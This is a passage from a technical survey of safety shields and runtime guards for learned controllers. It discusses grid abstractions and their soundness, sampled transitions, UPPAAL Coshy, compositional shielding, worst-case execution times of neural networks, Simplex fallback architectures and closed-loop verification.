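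| Width of speed cells | Longest stop in the abstraction | Latest time to brake at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never stops | none |
| 0.5 | 3 | x = 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | x = 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | x = 2.5 |

With cells of width 1, one period of braking can take the speed from 1 to 0.25, which is still in the slowest moving cell. The abstraction then contains a run in which the arm brakes forever without stopping, so the algorithm rejects every state in which the arm is moving. With width 0.5, the arm may drop by only one cell per period, so six cells take 3 time units. Width 0.25 gives the exact answer because each period of braking lowers the speed by 0.75, which is exactly three cells. Width 0.2 is finer but does worse because 0.75 is not a whole number of cells.

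All these errors are conservative. To see why, suppose the plant is in a state s inside a safe cell C, and the controller takes a permitted action a.

1. One period later, the plant is in some state s′, which belongs to some cell C′.
2. Since the plant has just moved from C to C′, the abstraction contains the transition C —a→ C′.
3. The shield permits a only if all such transitions lead to safe cells, so C′ is safe.
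4. Therefore s′ is a safe state, the controller again has a permitted action, and the argument repeats for the next period.

The proof requires a sound abstraction, meaning one that includes every transition the plant can make. Extra transitions, like those of the arm that never stops, can only remove cells from the safe set. A missing transition breaks the proof because the plant can then move to a cell that the algorithm did not check.

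### Finding the transitions

Even finding all the transitions from a single cell is a reachability question about a hybrid system. Brorholt and colleagues write this question out for the bouncing ball, assuming at most one bounce per decision period, and get a formula about polynomials. An algorithm can decide the formula, but it may need doubly exponential time. If the equations contain functions such as sines, the question can be undecidable.

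A program can instead calculate a set that is guaranteed to contain every successor. The reachability tool JuliaReach does this for the ball by dividing each 0.1-second decision period into 100 steps. The set may include states that the ball can't reach, but the abstraction is still sound.

Brorholt and colleagues chose a faster but unsound method. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate the plant from each point for one period, and record the cells in which the simulations end. They treat random effects as extra dimensions or use the worst case, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce. Every transition found this way is real, but the method may miss transitions that occur only from states between the sample points.

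They then tested each sampled shield on a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random. The results for the ball were as follows.

| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 samples per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
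| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The unsafe run at width 0.02 shows that missed transitions can cause real failures. The rejected initial state shows the opposite problem, where a sound but overly coarse calculation finds no shield even though one exists. JuliaReach also failed to find a shield at width 0.02, even though the ball is a fairly easy case for this tool because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

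In a separate check on 100 million random states, 3 samples per dimension predicted the next cell correctly more than 99% of the time, for cell widths up to 1. But a 120-second run contains 1,200 decisions, so an error rate of 1% would still mean about 12 unforeseen transitions per run. Most of these would be harmless because they would lead to safe cells.

The voltage converter, which raises 10 volts to 15 and must stay within half a volt of that target, is a clearer warning. With a cell width of 0.05 and 2 samples per dimension, the algorithm produced a shield in 41 seconds, and the random agent completed its million episodes without a failure. But with 3 or 4 samples, the algorithm rejected the initial state.

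Every sampled transition is real, so a complete list would include the ones found with 3 samples, and the initial state would fail with that list too. The algorithm therefore produced a shield with 2 samples only because it had missed transitions, and no proof based on this grid is possible. The shield may still be safe in practice, because a coarse cell groups states that behave differently, and the grid may reject a plant that a controller could keep safe. But neither the first run's output nor the million episodes showed that the proof was missing. At width 0.02, the algorithm produced a shield with 2, 3 and 4 samples. An engineer should increase the number of samples until the answer stops changing, although even a stable answer is not a proof.

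### What a million episodes establish

A million episodes without a failure establish a failure rate below about 5 per million at 99% confidence, by the calculation in the first section. This matches the lower limit of 99.9995% that Brorholt and colleagues print for the converter and two other plants. For the ball, however, they print 99.9999%, or at most 1 failure per million. The million episodes they report support only 99.9995%, and establishing the higher figure would take about 4.6 million episodes without a failure.

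The bound applies only to the random agent in the test, and a trained agent may concentrate on particular states. If hitting the ball is penalised, an efficient agent will wait as long as the shield allows and spend much of its time near the edge of the safe set. If the algorithm missed a transition there, the trained agent may encounter it more often than the random one did.

### Between two decisions

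Even with a complete list of transitions, the proof covers only the moments when the controller makes a decision. Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if the state is safe at each of these moments, and the grid does not record what happens between them.

The robot arm can be unsafe between two decision points even if it is safe at both. Suppose that at x = 4.9 it is braking and still has speed 0.6. It comes to rest 0.4 time units later, at x = 5.3. The decision points are x = 4.9, when nobody can be within reach yet, and x = 5.4, when the arm is at rest. Both states are safe, but from x = 5 to x = 5.3 the arm is moving while a person could be within reach.

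The same can happen in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, which notes that its examples require safety only at discrete points in time. In one example, an object circles the origin at one radian per time unit. In the version with a decision period of 1.2, an object at radius 2 travels 2.4 units along its circle between decisions. It could pass through a small obstacle on that stretch without being inside it at any decision point. The paper's satellite example has a decision period of 0.05, which reduces the distance to 0.1.

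An engineer can catch violations between decision points by making them permanent. The model enters an error location at the moment of the violation and never leaves it, so the violation is still detectable at the next decision point. In the platoon model later in this section, for example, two cars that touch enter a "damaged" state and stop. A sound reachability tool can also check the whole path rather than only its endpoint.

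If the plant has no jumps and its state never moves faster than L, a safety margin at the decision points can also protect the time between them. When decisions come every P time units, every intermediate state lies within LP/2 of a state at a decision point, so keeping the states at decision points at least LP/2 from danger is enough. The plant still moves continuously and only the safety check is intermittent, whereas in a tick-based model the whole system advances in discrete steps.

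### Automatic synthesis with UPPAAL Coshy

Researchers previously had to adapt the sampling method by hand to each plant. *Uppaal Coshy* describes a tool that applies it automatically to any UPPAAL model, including models with differential equations, random behaviour and calls to C programs. The user states the safety property and lists the variables for the grid, with bounds and a number of cells for each. The tool then samples points from every cell, simulates each action until the controller's next decision, and solves the resulting game. The time between decisions can vary, as in one version of the bouncing ball, where it is random between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds.

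This convenience adds several ways to lose the proof.

The tool chooses its initial set of safe cells by checking sample points, so it may miss a small unsafe area inside a cell. This check is exact when the property refers to an error location, because all states in a cell share the same location.

The earlier method covered the range of each random effect systematically. UPPAAL Coshy can't reliably detect where randomness enters a model, so it lets the simulator draw random values and repeats each simulation m times. In one benchmark, a player has to cover a distance before time runs out and chooses between a fast, expensive move and a slow, cheap one. With 4 samples in each of two dimensions and m = 20, the tool simulates every action 320 times per cell. If a dangerous outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 from every sample point, all 320 simulations would miss it with a probability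 of 0.999³²⁰, or about 73%. The game treats every possible outcome as a move the environment can make, so missing a dangerous outcome matters however rare it is.

Leaving a variable out of the grid saves time, but the tool then fixes that variable at its initial value. This is harmless for a cost counter, or for a clock that is always 0 when the controller acts, but it would be dangerous for the robot arm's speed. If the model started with the arm at speed 1.5, from which it takes 1 time unit to stop, the shield would allow braking as late as x = 4. An arm that started braking there at speed 3 would stop at x = 6.

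**States outside the grid.** The user can set the tool to report an error when a simulation leaves the grid, to treat all states outside it as safe or all as unsafe, or to decide by sampling them. The ball's grid covers speeds up to 13 metres per second, and a ball falling from rest above 8.6 metres exceeds this before it lands. If outside states count as unsafe, the shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast. If they count as safe, the shield permits more, but any run that leaves the grid counts as safe whatever happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank shield had the same weakness after a burst pipe.

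The tool's test evidence is also weaker than in the earlier study. With 10,000 runs and no failures, UPPAAL gives a failure probability of at most 0.00053 for the ball. The paper reports in its benchmark results that all shields are at least 99.47% safe, but a limit of 0.00053 corresponds to 99.947%, so the printed figure is probably missing a digit.

### How quickly the cells multiply

*Uppaal Coshy* uses a grid of 1.43 million cells for the ball (1,300 velocity intervals × 550 position intervals × 2 locations), and synthesis took 218 seconds. The paper describes a compact way to store the result, but the tool must still examine the full grid first.

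With 100 cells per dimension, a grid has 100ᵏ cells in k dimensions. Sampling 4 points per dimension adds another exponential factor, since each cell then needs 4ᵏ simulations per action. For the ball at a cell width of 0.01, Brorholt and colleagues' program ran about 100,000 simulations per second, judging by the number of cells and the total time. At that rate, the computing time per action grows as follows.

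| Dimensions | Cells | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,300 years |

Parallel computers would help with four dimensions but hardly with six, where storing one bit per cell would take 125 gigabytes for each action. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. An aircraft or a robot with several joints has more than six state variables.

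### Restoring the proof

Control theorists have found general conditions under which a strategy designed for a finite model also works on a continuous plant. An *approximate simulation* pairs plant states with model states so that the two stay within a distance ε of each other under matching actions. If the strategy keeps the model more than ε away from every bad state, the plant never enters one.

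A *feedback refinement relation* requires that the plant can carry out every action the model permits, and that the model includes every successor the plant can have. When the list of transitions is complete, the relation between a state and its cell meets both requirements. The controller then needs to know only which cell the plant is in, so a sensor that reports the cell is accurate enough.

Both kinds of relation specify what a tool must prove about its abstraction, but neither reduces the number of cells by itself. Tools can use fewer cells by making them coarse where possible and fine only where necessary, or by computing transitions only when the search needs them. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* lists several such methods, including some with ellipsoidal cells, and proposes changing the coordinates instead.

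### Better coordinates

The robot arm's grid gave the exact answer when its cells matched the braking steps, and a better coordinate makes this match automatic. Let T = x + s/1.5, the value x will have when the arm stops if it brakes from now on. During braking, x rises exactly as fast as s/1.5 falls, so T stays constant. Each period without braking raises T by 0.5. A state is dangerous if the arm is moving and T > 5, and cells of width 0.5 along this single dimension give the exact limit, x = 3 at top speed.

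The circling object works in the same way. On a square grid with cells of width 1 and an obstacle at the centre, some state in every cell leads to a cell that the algorithm has already rejected, so the algorithm ends with no safe cells. The object's radius never changes, so on a grid in polar coordinates no cell outside the obstacle leads into it, and the first marking of unsafe cells is final.

The program computes transitions in the new coordinates by mapping a cell back to the original state space, letting the plant run for one period, and mapping the result forward again. The paper proves that this is sound for any transformation. If several original states share new coordinates, the program has to consider all of them, which can make the shield stricter but not unsafe.

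| Plant | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

For the ball, the new coordinates are velocity and mechanical energy, which stays constant between bounces. Energy and height would not work, because they don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and the algorithm rejects every cell when it uses them.

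No useful constant was available for the pole, so the researchers derived a transformation from the plant's approximate behaviour. They ran only three rounds of the safety computation on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the middle of the resulting safe area, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. The transformation saved little on such a small grid, and they have not yet turned the approach into a general method.

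These experiments still found their transitions by sampling, so using a smaller grid didn't restore the proof. But it could make a proof practical to compute. JuliaReach took 41 hours for 3.6 million cells, or about 0.04 seconds per cell, so 650 cells would take less than half a minute at that rate. However, the larger cells might make the calculated sets too coarse to find a shield, and the paper doesn't report testing this.

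### Splitting the system into parts

When a plant consists of several similar machines, each can have its own shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this idea to a platoon of cars with the same three accelerations as in Bloem and colleagues' experiment. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them.

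If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and distances in whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 combinations of speeds and distances. Three cars have about 164 million, and ten cars have more than 10³². The researchers stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, computing the joint shield took 78 minutes, and computing separate shields took 3 seconds.

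Separate shields need an agreement about who is responsible for what. A car between two others can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and a collision would leave it damaged, stationary and unable to control its distance to the car in front, so it has no safe strategy on its own. The solution is to let each car assume, as human drivers do, that the car behind will keep its distance.

The proof handles the cars in a fixed order, starting from the back. The last car has no car behind it and guarantees its distance without any assumptions. Each subsequent car may rely only on the guarantees of cars earlier in the order. This prevents circular reasoning, in which two cars would each be safe only because the other was. The shields don't need to communicate while driving, because their guarantees are agreed during synthesis.

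Brorholt and colleagues used one local shield for all the followers in a platoon of ten cars, since the followers all have the same task. Computing the shield for the full range of distances took 6.5 seconds. But the engineer has to supply the guarantees, and the researchers call finding them an art.

A fixed order can also exclude good joint behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. If the second agent promises to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1, which may give the team a higher reward.

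Their method checks a complete set of such promises at once, so the promises may depend on each other in a circle. This is sound because a single fixed-point computation shows that the local shields keep all the promises together. A learning algorithm then chooses the set that earns the most reward. The method starts from a finite abstraction that must be exact for the problem, so it doesn't solve how to abstract a continuous plant.

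These studies from 2024 to 2026 covered only a few dimensions at once unless they split the system. The grids for the satellite, the ball and the pole had two dimensions each, and UPPAAL Coshy's largest grid covered two continuous variables and a location. The joint shield for three cars covered five variables, but only with the shorter distances. The ten-car platoon has 19 variables (ten speeds and nine distances), but no single computation involved more than three of them.

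The platoon's proof applies to a model with finitely many speeds and distances. If the cars moved continuously, each local shield would need a sound grid in three dimensions. Computing that grid with 100 cells per dimension and three actions would take about 17 hours at JuliaReach's speed for the bouncing ball, provided the grid was fine enough to find a shield.

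## Can the learned agent and its guard meet the deadline?

A shield may take 17 hours to compute, but this is done before the cars start driving. On the road, only the policy's choice of action and the guard's check of that action have to meet a deadline. A guard is a shield or any other component that can overrule the policy.

Safety requires a time bound for the guard but not for the policy, as long as a safe fallback exists in every state that the guard lets the plant enter. Suppose the robot arm's policy usually returns an action within 0.1 time units but sometimes takes 4. If no action has arrived by the last sample at which waiting is safe, the guard brakes, and the arm stops in time even if the policy never returns one. But if the guard is late, nothing else will send the brake command. The arm can always brake, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre.

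This argument doesn't extend to goals. If the policy is always late, a welding arm spoils every weld, and a delivery robot whose fallback is to stand still never delivers anything. To guarantee a goal, the engineer needs either a time bound for the policy or a fallback that reaches the goal by itself, such as moving at full speed in the CommonUppRoad example.

### Bounding a program's running time

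A program's worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long it can take to run on given hardware. Tools usually derive it from the compiled program in four steps.

1. They divide the program into blocks of instructions without jumps and work out which block can follow which.
2. They find the largest number of times each loop can repeat.
3. They use a model of the processor to bound the number of cycles cᵢ that block i can take.
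4. They maximise Σ cᵢnᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of times block i runs, over all counts that fit the program's structure.

Timing the program on many inputs is easier but doesn't give an upper bound on its execution time. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) explains that the tests may miss the worst input or the worst initial hardware state.

A fixed feed-forward network suits the analysis well, because its loops repeat the same number of times for every input. A network with 25 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 3 outputs performs 25 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 3 = 5,888 multiplications and computes 131 unit outputs. If a multiplication takes at most 12 cycles and finishing a unit takes at most 40, the bound is 75,896 cycles, or 0.76 milliseconds at 100 MHz. A model that generates words until it produces a stop signal has no such bound unless the engineer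 limits the number of words.

*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports a time bound for a neural controller that must produce a command for a model racing car every 100 milliseconds. On Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, the controller always finishes within 82.83 milliseconds. This result requires fixed-point arithmetic, because the time for each floating-point operation was too hard to predict for the deadline to be guaranteed.

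### Caches, shared memory and graphics processors

Most processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. If reading a weight from main memory takes 100 extra cycles and the analysis can't show that any of the weights will be in the cache, the bound for the small network rises from 0.76 to 6.6 milliseconds. The engineer has to reserve that much time even if the program never runs that slowly.

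Cores that share memory can also delay each other. ACETONE turns trained networks into simple C code for aircraft systems. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) divided an image-recognition network among four cores. This lowered the bound on execution time by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two layers that can't run in parallel account for 83% of the total.

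The paper's analysis tool doesn't support the board that ran the code, so the bounds are for a different processor. For the board itself, the paper reports measurements but no bound. Loading the input took 3.4 times as many cycles with four cores as with one, because the cores competed for memory. The analysis accounts for this interference only through a safety margin, and the paper doesn't derive how large that margin must be.

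Graphics processors (GPUs) are even harder to analyse. They run thousands of operations in parallel, and *Work-in-Progress* (2024) notes that their designers optimise them for average speed. *DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for networks that share a GPU, predicts running times from the longest recent run because worst-case estimates are too conservative. That is reasonable for soft deadlines, which a system may occasionally miss, but the next run can always take longer.

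Another option is to build hardware that is easy to analyse. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) gives each core its own local memory, so that the cores can't interfere with each other. A separate management core copies data between these memories and the main memory on a fixed schedule. The schedule can be set in advance because the data in a feed-forward network take the same route for every input. Only the main memory's response time varies, and the schedule has to allow for its worst case.

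The running time varied very little over 100 test runs. But the best configuration, a prototype on a programmable chip, would take about 4.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, and the group has not yet compiled whole networks for it.

### What measurements show

*Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports response times for eleven networks on the real-time computers of DIII-D, an experimental fusion reactor in the United States. Many of these networks must respond every millisecond. The table gives response times in microseconds for four of the eleven, each running alone. The 99% columns show the time within which 99% of responses arrived.

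| Network | Parameters | One CPU core, 99% | One CPU core, slowest | GPU, 99% | GPU, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-instability predictor | 3,000 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 28 | 69 |
| Tearing-mode predictor | 12,000 | 16 | 120 | 97 | 133 |
| Plasma-profile reconstruction | 160,000 | 102 | 119 | 216 | 251 |
| Particle-image model | 1.4 million | 203 | 205 | 82 | 117 |

The small networks ran faster on a single CPU core than on a GPU, because a GPU takes a fixed time to copy data and start work. The tearing-mode predictor's slowest response took 7.5 times as long as its 99th-percentile time, so an engineer who planned around the 99th percentile would have badly underestimated the longest delay.

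No network missed a deadline when it ran alone with real-time priority. But a 20-second run contains only 20,000 deadlines of one millisecond. The calculation in the first section therefore bounds the miss rate only to below 2.3 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, which would allow a miss every 4.3 seconds on average. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but they often have a common cause.

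When four other programs kept the same core busy, the profile reconstruction missed 19,935 of its 20,000 deadlines under ordinary scheduling and none with real-time priority. Its slowest response with real-time priority took 343 microseconds. A guard that shares a computer with a learned controller also needs real-time priority, because otherwise the controller can delay the guard that is supposed to overrule it.

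Failures were harder to predict when networks shared a GPU. After the researchers added two large networks, the small networks missed 8.8% of their one-millisecond deadlines despite having priority, because the GPU doesn't interrupt a computation it has started. Merging all networks that ran at the same rate into one program prevented the misses, but each answer then took 823 microseconds, four times the budget for predicting edge instabilities.

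When Chen and colleagues moved the small networks to the CPU, one of the large networks began to miss deadlines, 112 out of 36,000. With less work, the GPU now had idle periods in which it lowered its clock speed, and 104 of the misses happened at the lower speed. They conclude that engineers have to test all the networks together at their real rates.

The computer that controls the GPU is another source of delay. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran image classifiers while other programs used the disk and memory heavily. One classifier had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest, even though the program that started each run had a processor core to itself.

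The NVIDIA researchers then moved the whole loop onto the GPU. The CPU starts the loop once, and the GPU then checks for new sensor data, runs the network and sends the output. The gap between the fastest and slowest runs shrank to between 9 and 86 microseconds for the five classifiers. Several loops on one GPU still slowed each other down through its shared caches and memory, so this change removes one cause of delay but does not guarantee a maximum delay.

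### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

If nobody can bound the policy's running time, the system needs a component that can take over. The *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

- an *advanced controller*, which performs well but which nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
- a *baseline controller*, which is simpler and keeps the plant safe from a known set of states;
- a *decision module*, which chooses whose commands reach the plant.

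Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, follows this pattern. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's fallback as a predefined roll and pull manoeuvre.

Simplex and a post-shield both replace unsafe commands. Simplex interferes more, because it hands control to one particular controller, while a shield lets the agent take any action that is still safe. But with Simplex the engineer has to verify only one fallback strategy and doesn't need to compute the most permissive one.

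### When to switch

Let R be the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe forever. The decision module must switch to the baseline controller before the plant leaves R, because the baseline controller may fail from states outside it. How early the module must switch depends on its own timing.

Suppose that it checks the plant every P time units and that a switch takes effect at most d after the check. If it lets the advanced controller continue now, the next check comes P later, and the baseline controller may take over only after P + d. Until then, the advanced controller may send any command at all. The decision module may therefore let it continue from state s only if

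every state that the plant can reach from s within P + d, under any commands, lies in R.

For the robot arm, the baseline controller brakes immediately and R contains the approach states with x ≤ 3. The condition becomes x + P + d ≤ 3, the same limit as for a sampled controller with delayed commands.

A vehicle driving towards a wall shows how the condition works for continuous motion. Let v be its speed, a its greatest acceleration and b its deceleration when braking, and write T = P + d. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole time T before it starts to brake, so it needs a distance of

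vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With v = 2 m/s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², a guard that could act instantly would need 1 metre. With P = 0.1 seconds and d = 0.05 seconds, the distance is 1.47 metres, and with T = 0.5 seconds it is 2.69 metres. A slower guard has to intervene earlier, which leaves the learned controller less room.

The advanced controller's running time doesn't appear in the formula, so a network that takes 5 seconds to produce an output results in poor driving but can't cause a collision with the wall. For systems with many parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives a separate switching rule for each part, based on permitted assumptions about the others. This avoids the very large state space of a combined model.

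### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

The classical architecture relies on a proof for the baseline controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the plant to a state where it can stay safe, and the decision module stores the last sequence that passed its check. The module carries out a new command from the advanced controller only if a safe sequence also exists for the state after that command. Otherwise, it continues with the stored sequence.

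The architecture is then provably safe even if either controller is a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. They sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. However, the decision module has to predict the plant's behaviour while the plant is moving. Verifying the baseline controller in advance moves this work to the design stage and makes the guard faster.

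### How much time and memory a guard needs

The fastest guard is a table that lists the permitted actions for every cell of the grid. The program finds the right entry with one subtraction and one division per dimension, whatever the state. UPPAAL Coshy's bouncing-ball shield has 1.43 million cells and two actions, so its table needs about 360 kilobytes at one bit per action, which may be too much for a small embedded processor.

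Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* therefore includes an algorithm that merges cells into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree. Each node of the tree compares one variable with a number, and each leaf holds a set of actions. The algorithm starts from one cell and repeatedly tries to extend the box by one grid line in a randomly chosen dimension. An extension has to satisfy three rules:

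- All cells in the box permit the same actions.
- The box doesn't overlap a finished box.
- The box doesn't cut a remaining piece in two.

The last rule prevents the number of pieces from growing. If an extension breaks it, the algorithm tries extending the box to the far edge of the piece that the first extension would have cut. If that fails, or if the extension breaks another rule, the algorithm stops extending the box in that dimension. When no dimensions are left, the box is finished, and the algorithm starts again from another cell.

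| Plant | Cells | Boxes after merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The smaller shield permits the same actions as the original, so merging neither adds nor removes errors. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest number of boxes, and it still needs the full grid as input. A lookup now takes one comparison per level of the tree. With one leaf per box, the ball's tree has at least 12 levels, and an unbalanced tree could have many more. The engineer can count the levels before deployment and use them to calculate the guard's worst-case time.

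A short program can replace the grid. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding a simple program that imitates a trained network, together with a set of states that the plant provably never leaves under that program. The guard predicts the next state under the network's action and uses the program's action instead if the prediction lies outside the set. For a plant with eight variables and two control inputs, a program that computes a linear function of the state needs 16 multiplications, and a quadratic polynomial defining the set has at most 36 quadratic terms. The execution time of both is easy to bound, but for a complicated plant there may be no program and set simple enough to prove safe.

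### Computing the shield during operation

When the state space is too large to analyse in advance, the guard can examine only the near future. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) does this in the time between decisions. While a robot drives along a corridor, the guard calculates how risky each turn at the next junction would be, considering everything other agents might do in the next few steps. It then blocks turns that are much riskier than the safest one.

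The method was tested on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, with 200 calculations timed for each number of steps. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. For 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grew exponentially, and near 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. An earlier project needed about 6 hours to calculate a shield in advance for a similar problem with only 10 steps.

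The method has no worst-case time bound, so the agent may reach a junction before the calculation ends. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can do something harmless in the meantime, such as wait. A timer has to trigger this fallback, because the calculation may still be running when the fallback is needed. A guard that stores a verified sequence of commands, as in black-box Simplex, can continue with that sequence, provided the check ends or the timer stops the check before the next command is due.

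If the shield overruns its deadline, letting the agent's action through unchecked would be the worst choice. In most of their experiments with deep networks, policies trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one. Even when the shield answers on time, it checks only the chosen number of steps ahead, and the agent may still reach a state from which every action is dangerous.

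### Large robot models

The gap between the policy's speed and the plant's is widest for *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* report (2025) reports a delay of about 250 milliseconds from observation to action, with part of the model running in a data centre, and a control rate of 50 commands per second. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) takes about 64 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU to produce 16 actions. Helix (2025), from the robotics company Figure, runs its large model 7 to 9 times per second and a smaller network 200 times per second.

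A model that takes 250 milliseconds to run can support 50 commands per second because each run produces a *chunk*, a sequence of future actions. With asynchronous execution, the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a method that makes the transition between chunks smooth. It fixes the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

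Chunks increase the number of commands per second but don't shorten the robot's reaction time. If the model runs continuously and each run takes L, the robot may not observe an event that happens just after one observation until the next, up to L later, and the resulting actions arrive another L after that. With L = 250 milliseconds, the robot may take half a second to react, during which a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 75 centimetres.

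Chunks don't provide a worst-case bound either. Fifty actions of 20 milliseconds each cover one second from the observation that produced them, so the robot always has a command only if any two successive model runs take at most a second in total. A network failure or a busy GPU can make them take longer, and the robot then needs a fallback. Moving the loop onto the GPU would remove some of these delays, but in October 2026 Sinha and colleagues still listed this as future work for models like GR00T N1. Until worst-case bounds exist, safety has to come from a separate guard with its own sensors and a short decision period.

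### Missing some deadlines

Some plants can tolerate an occasional late command. A *weakly hard* constraint allows at most m missed deadlines in any k consecutive periods. This is stricter than a limit on the average miss rate, because a controller that misses 1% of its deadlines might miss ten in a row and then none of the next 990.

For the sampled robot arm, suppose that a missed deadline means the command from that sample never takes effect. In the worst case, somebody trips the curtain just after a sample and the controller misses the next m deadlines. If m is less than k, the command after those takes effect no later than

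x = (m + 1)P + d,

which must be at most 3. With P = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the arm tolerates four misses in a row. The value of k makes no further difference, because the arm needs only one successful command.

How often the controller misses its deadline matters for a plant that needs time to recover. Suppose a control error doubles in each period with a missed deadline and shrinks to 0.8 of its size in every other period. With one miss in every five periods, the error changes by a factor of 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82 over those five periods and eventually dies out. With one miss in every four, the factor is 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02, and the error slowly grows.

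The fusion network missed only 0.3% of its deadlines (112 of 36,000), but that rate doesn't establish any weakly hard constraint. Most of its misses happened at the GPU's lower clock speed, so they may well have come in clusters. An engineer who can't prove a limit on the misses can have the guard count them and switch to the fallback when the count reaches m. The switching condition must then leave enough room for the fallback to take over after m misses.

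## Can the neural network itself be proved safe in the loop?

*Closed-loop verification* tries to prove that one trained network with fixed weights, running together with a model of one plant, never steers the plant into danger. With such a proof, the network doesn't need a second program to overrule it, which would also have to finish on time.

### A property of the network alone

Most research on neural-network verification addresses a simpler problem than safety in the loop. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program tries either to prove that every input in the range gives an output that meets the condition or to find one that doesn't. This check is *open-loop* because it covers a single execution of the network and leaves out the plant.

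Suppose a network drives a vehicle towards a wall, and a verifier proves that the network commands full braking at any speed once the wall is less than 3 metres away. Full braking decelerates the vehicle at 2 m/s². The vehicle needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s but 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so it can hit the wall even though the network has the proven property.

A network can also satisfy an open-loop property at every step and still be unsafe over a series of decisions. For example, a collision-avoidance network might be required to command a turn whenever another aircraft is dead ahead. If it alternates between left and right every second, each output satisfies the property, but the aircraft flies almost straight on. Conversely, a network can fail an open-loop check and still be safe if the plant never produces the inputs on which it fails.

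### Following the reachable states

A closed-loop verifier usually encloses all the states that the system can reach, one decision period at a time.

1. It encloses the possible initial states in a set, such as a box.
2. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every state in the set.
3. It lets the plant model run for one period under every command within those bounds, and encloses all the states along the way.
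4. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, it takes the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and returns to step 2, until it reaches the time horizon.

If the enclosure never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon. If it does contain one, the result is "unknown", because the enclosure may include states that the plant can't reach. Tools therefore also search for an actual run that reaches an unsafe state, which would prove the system unsafe.

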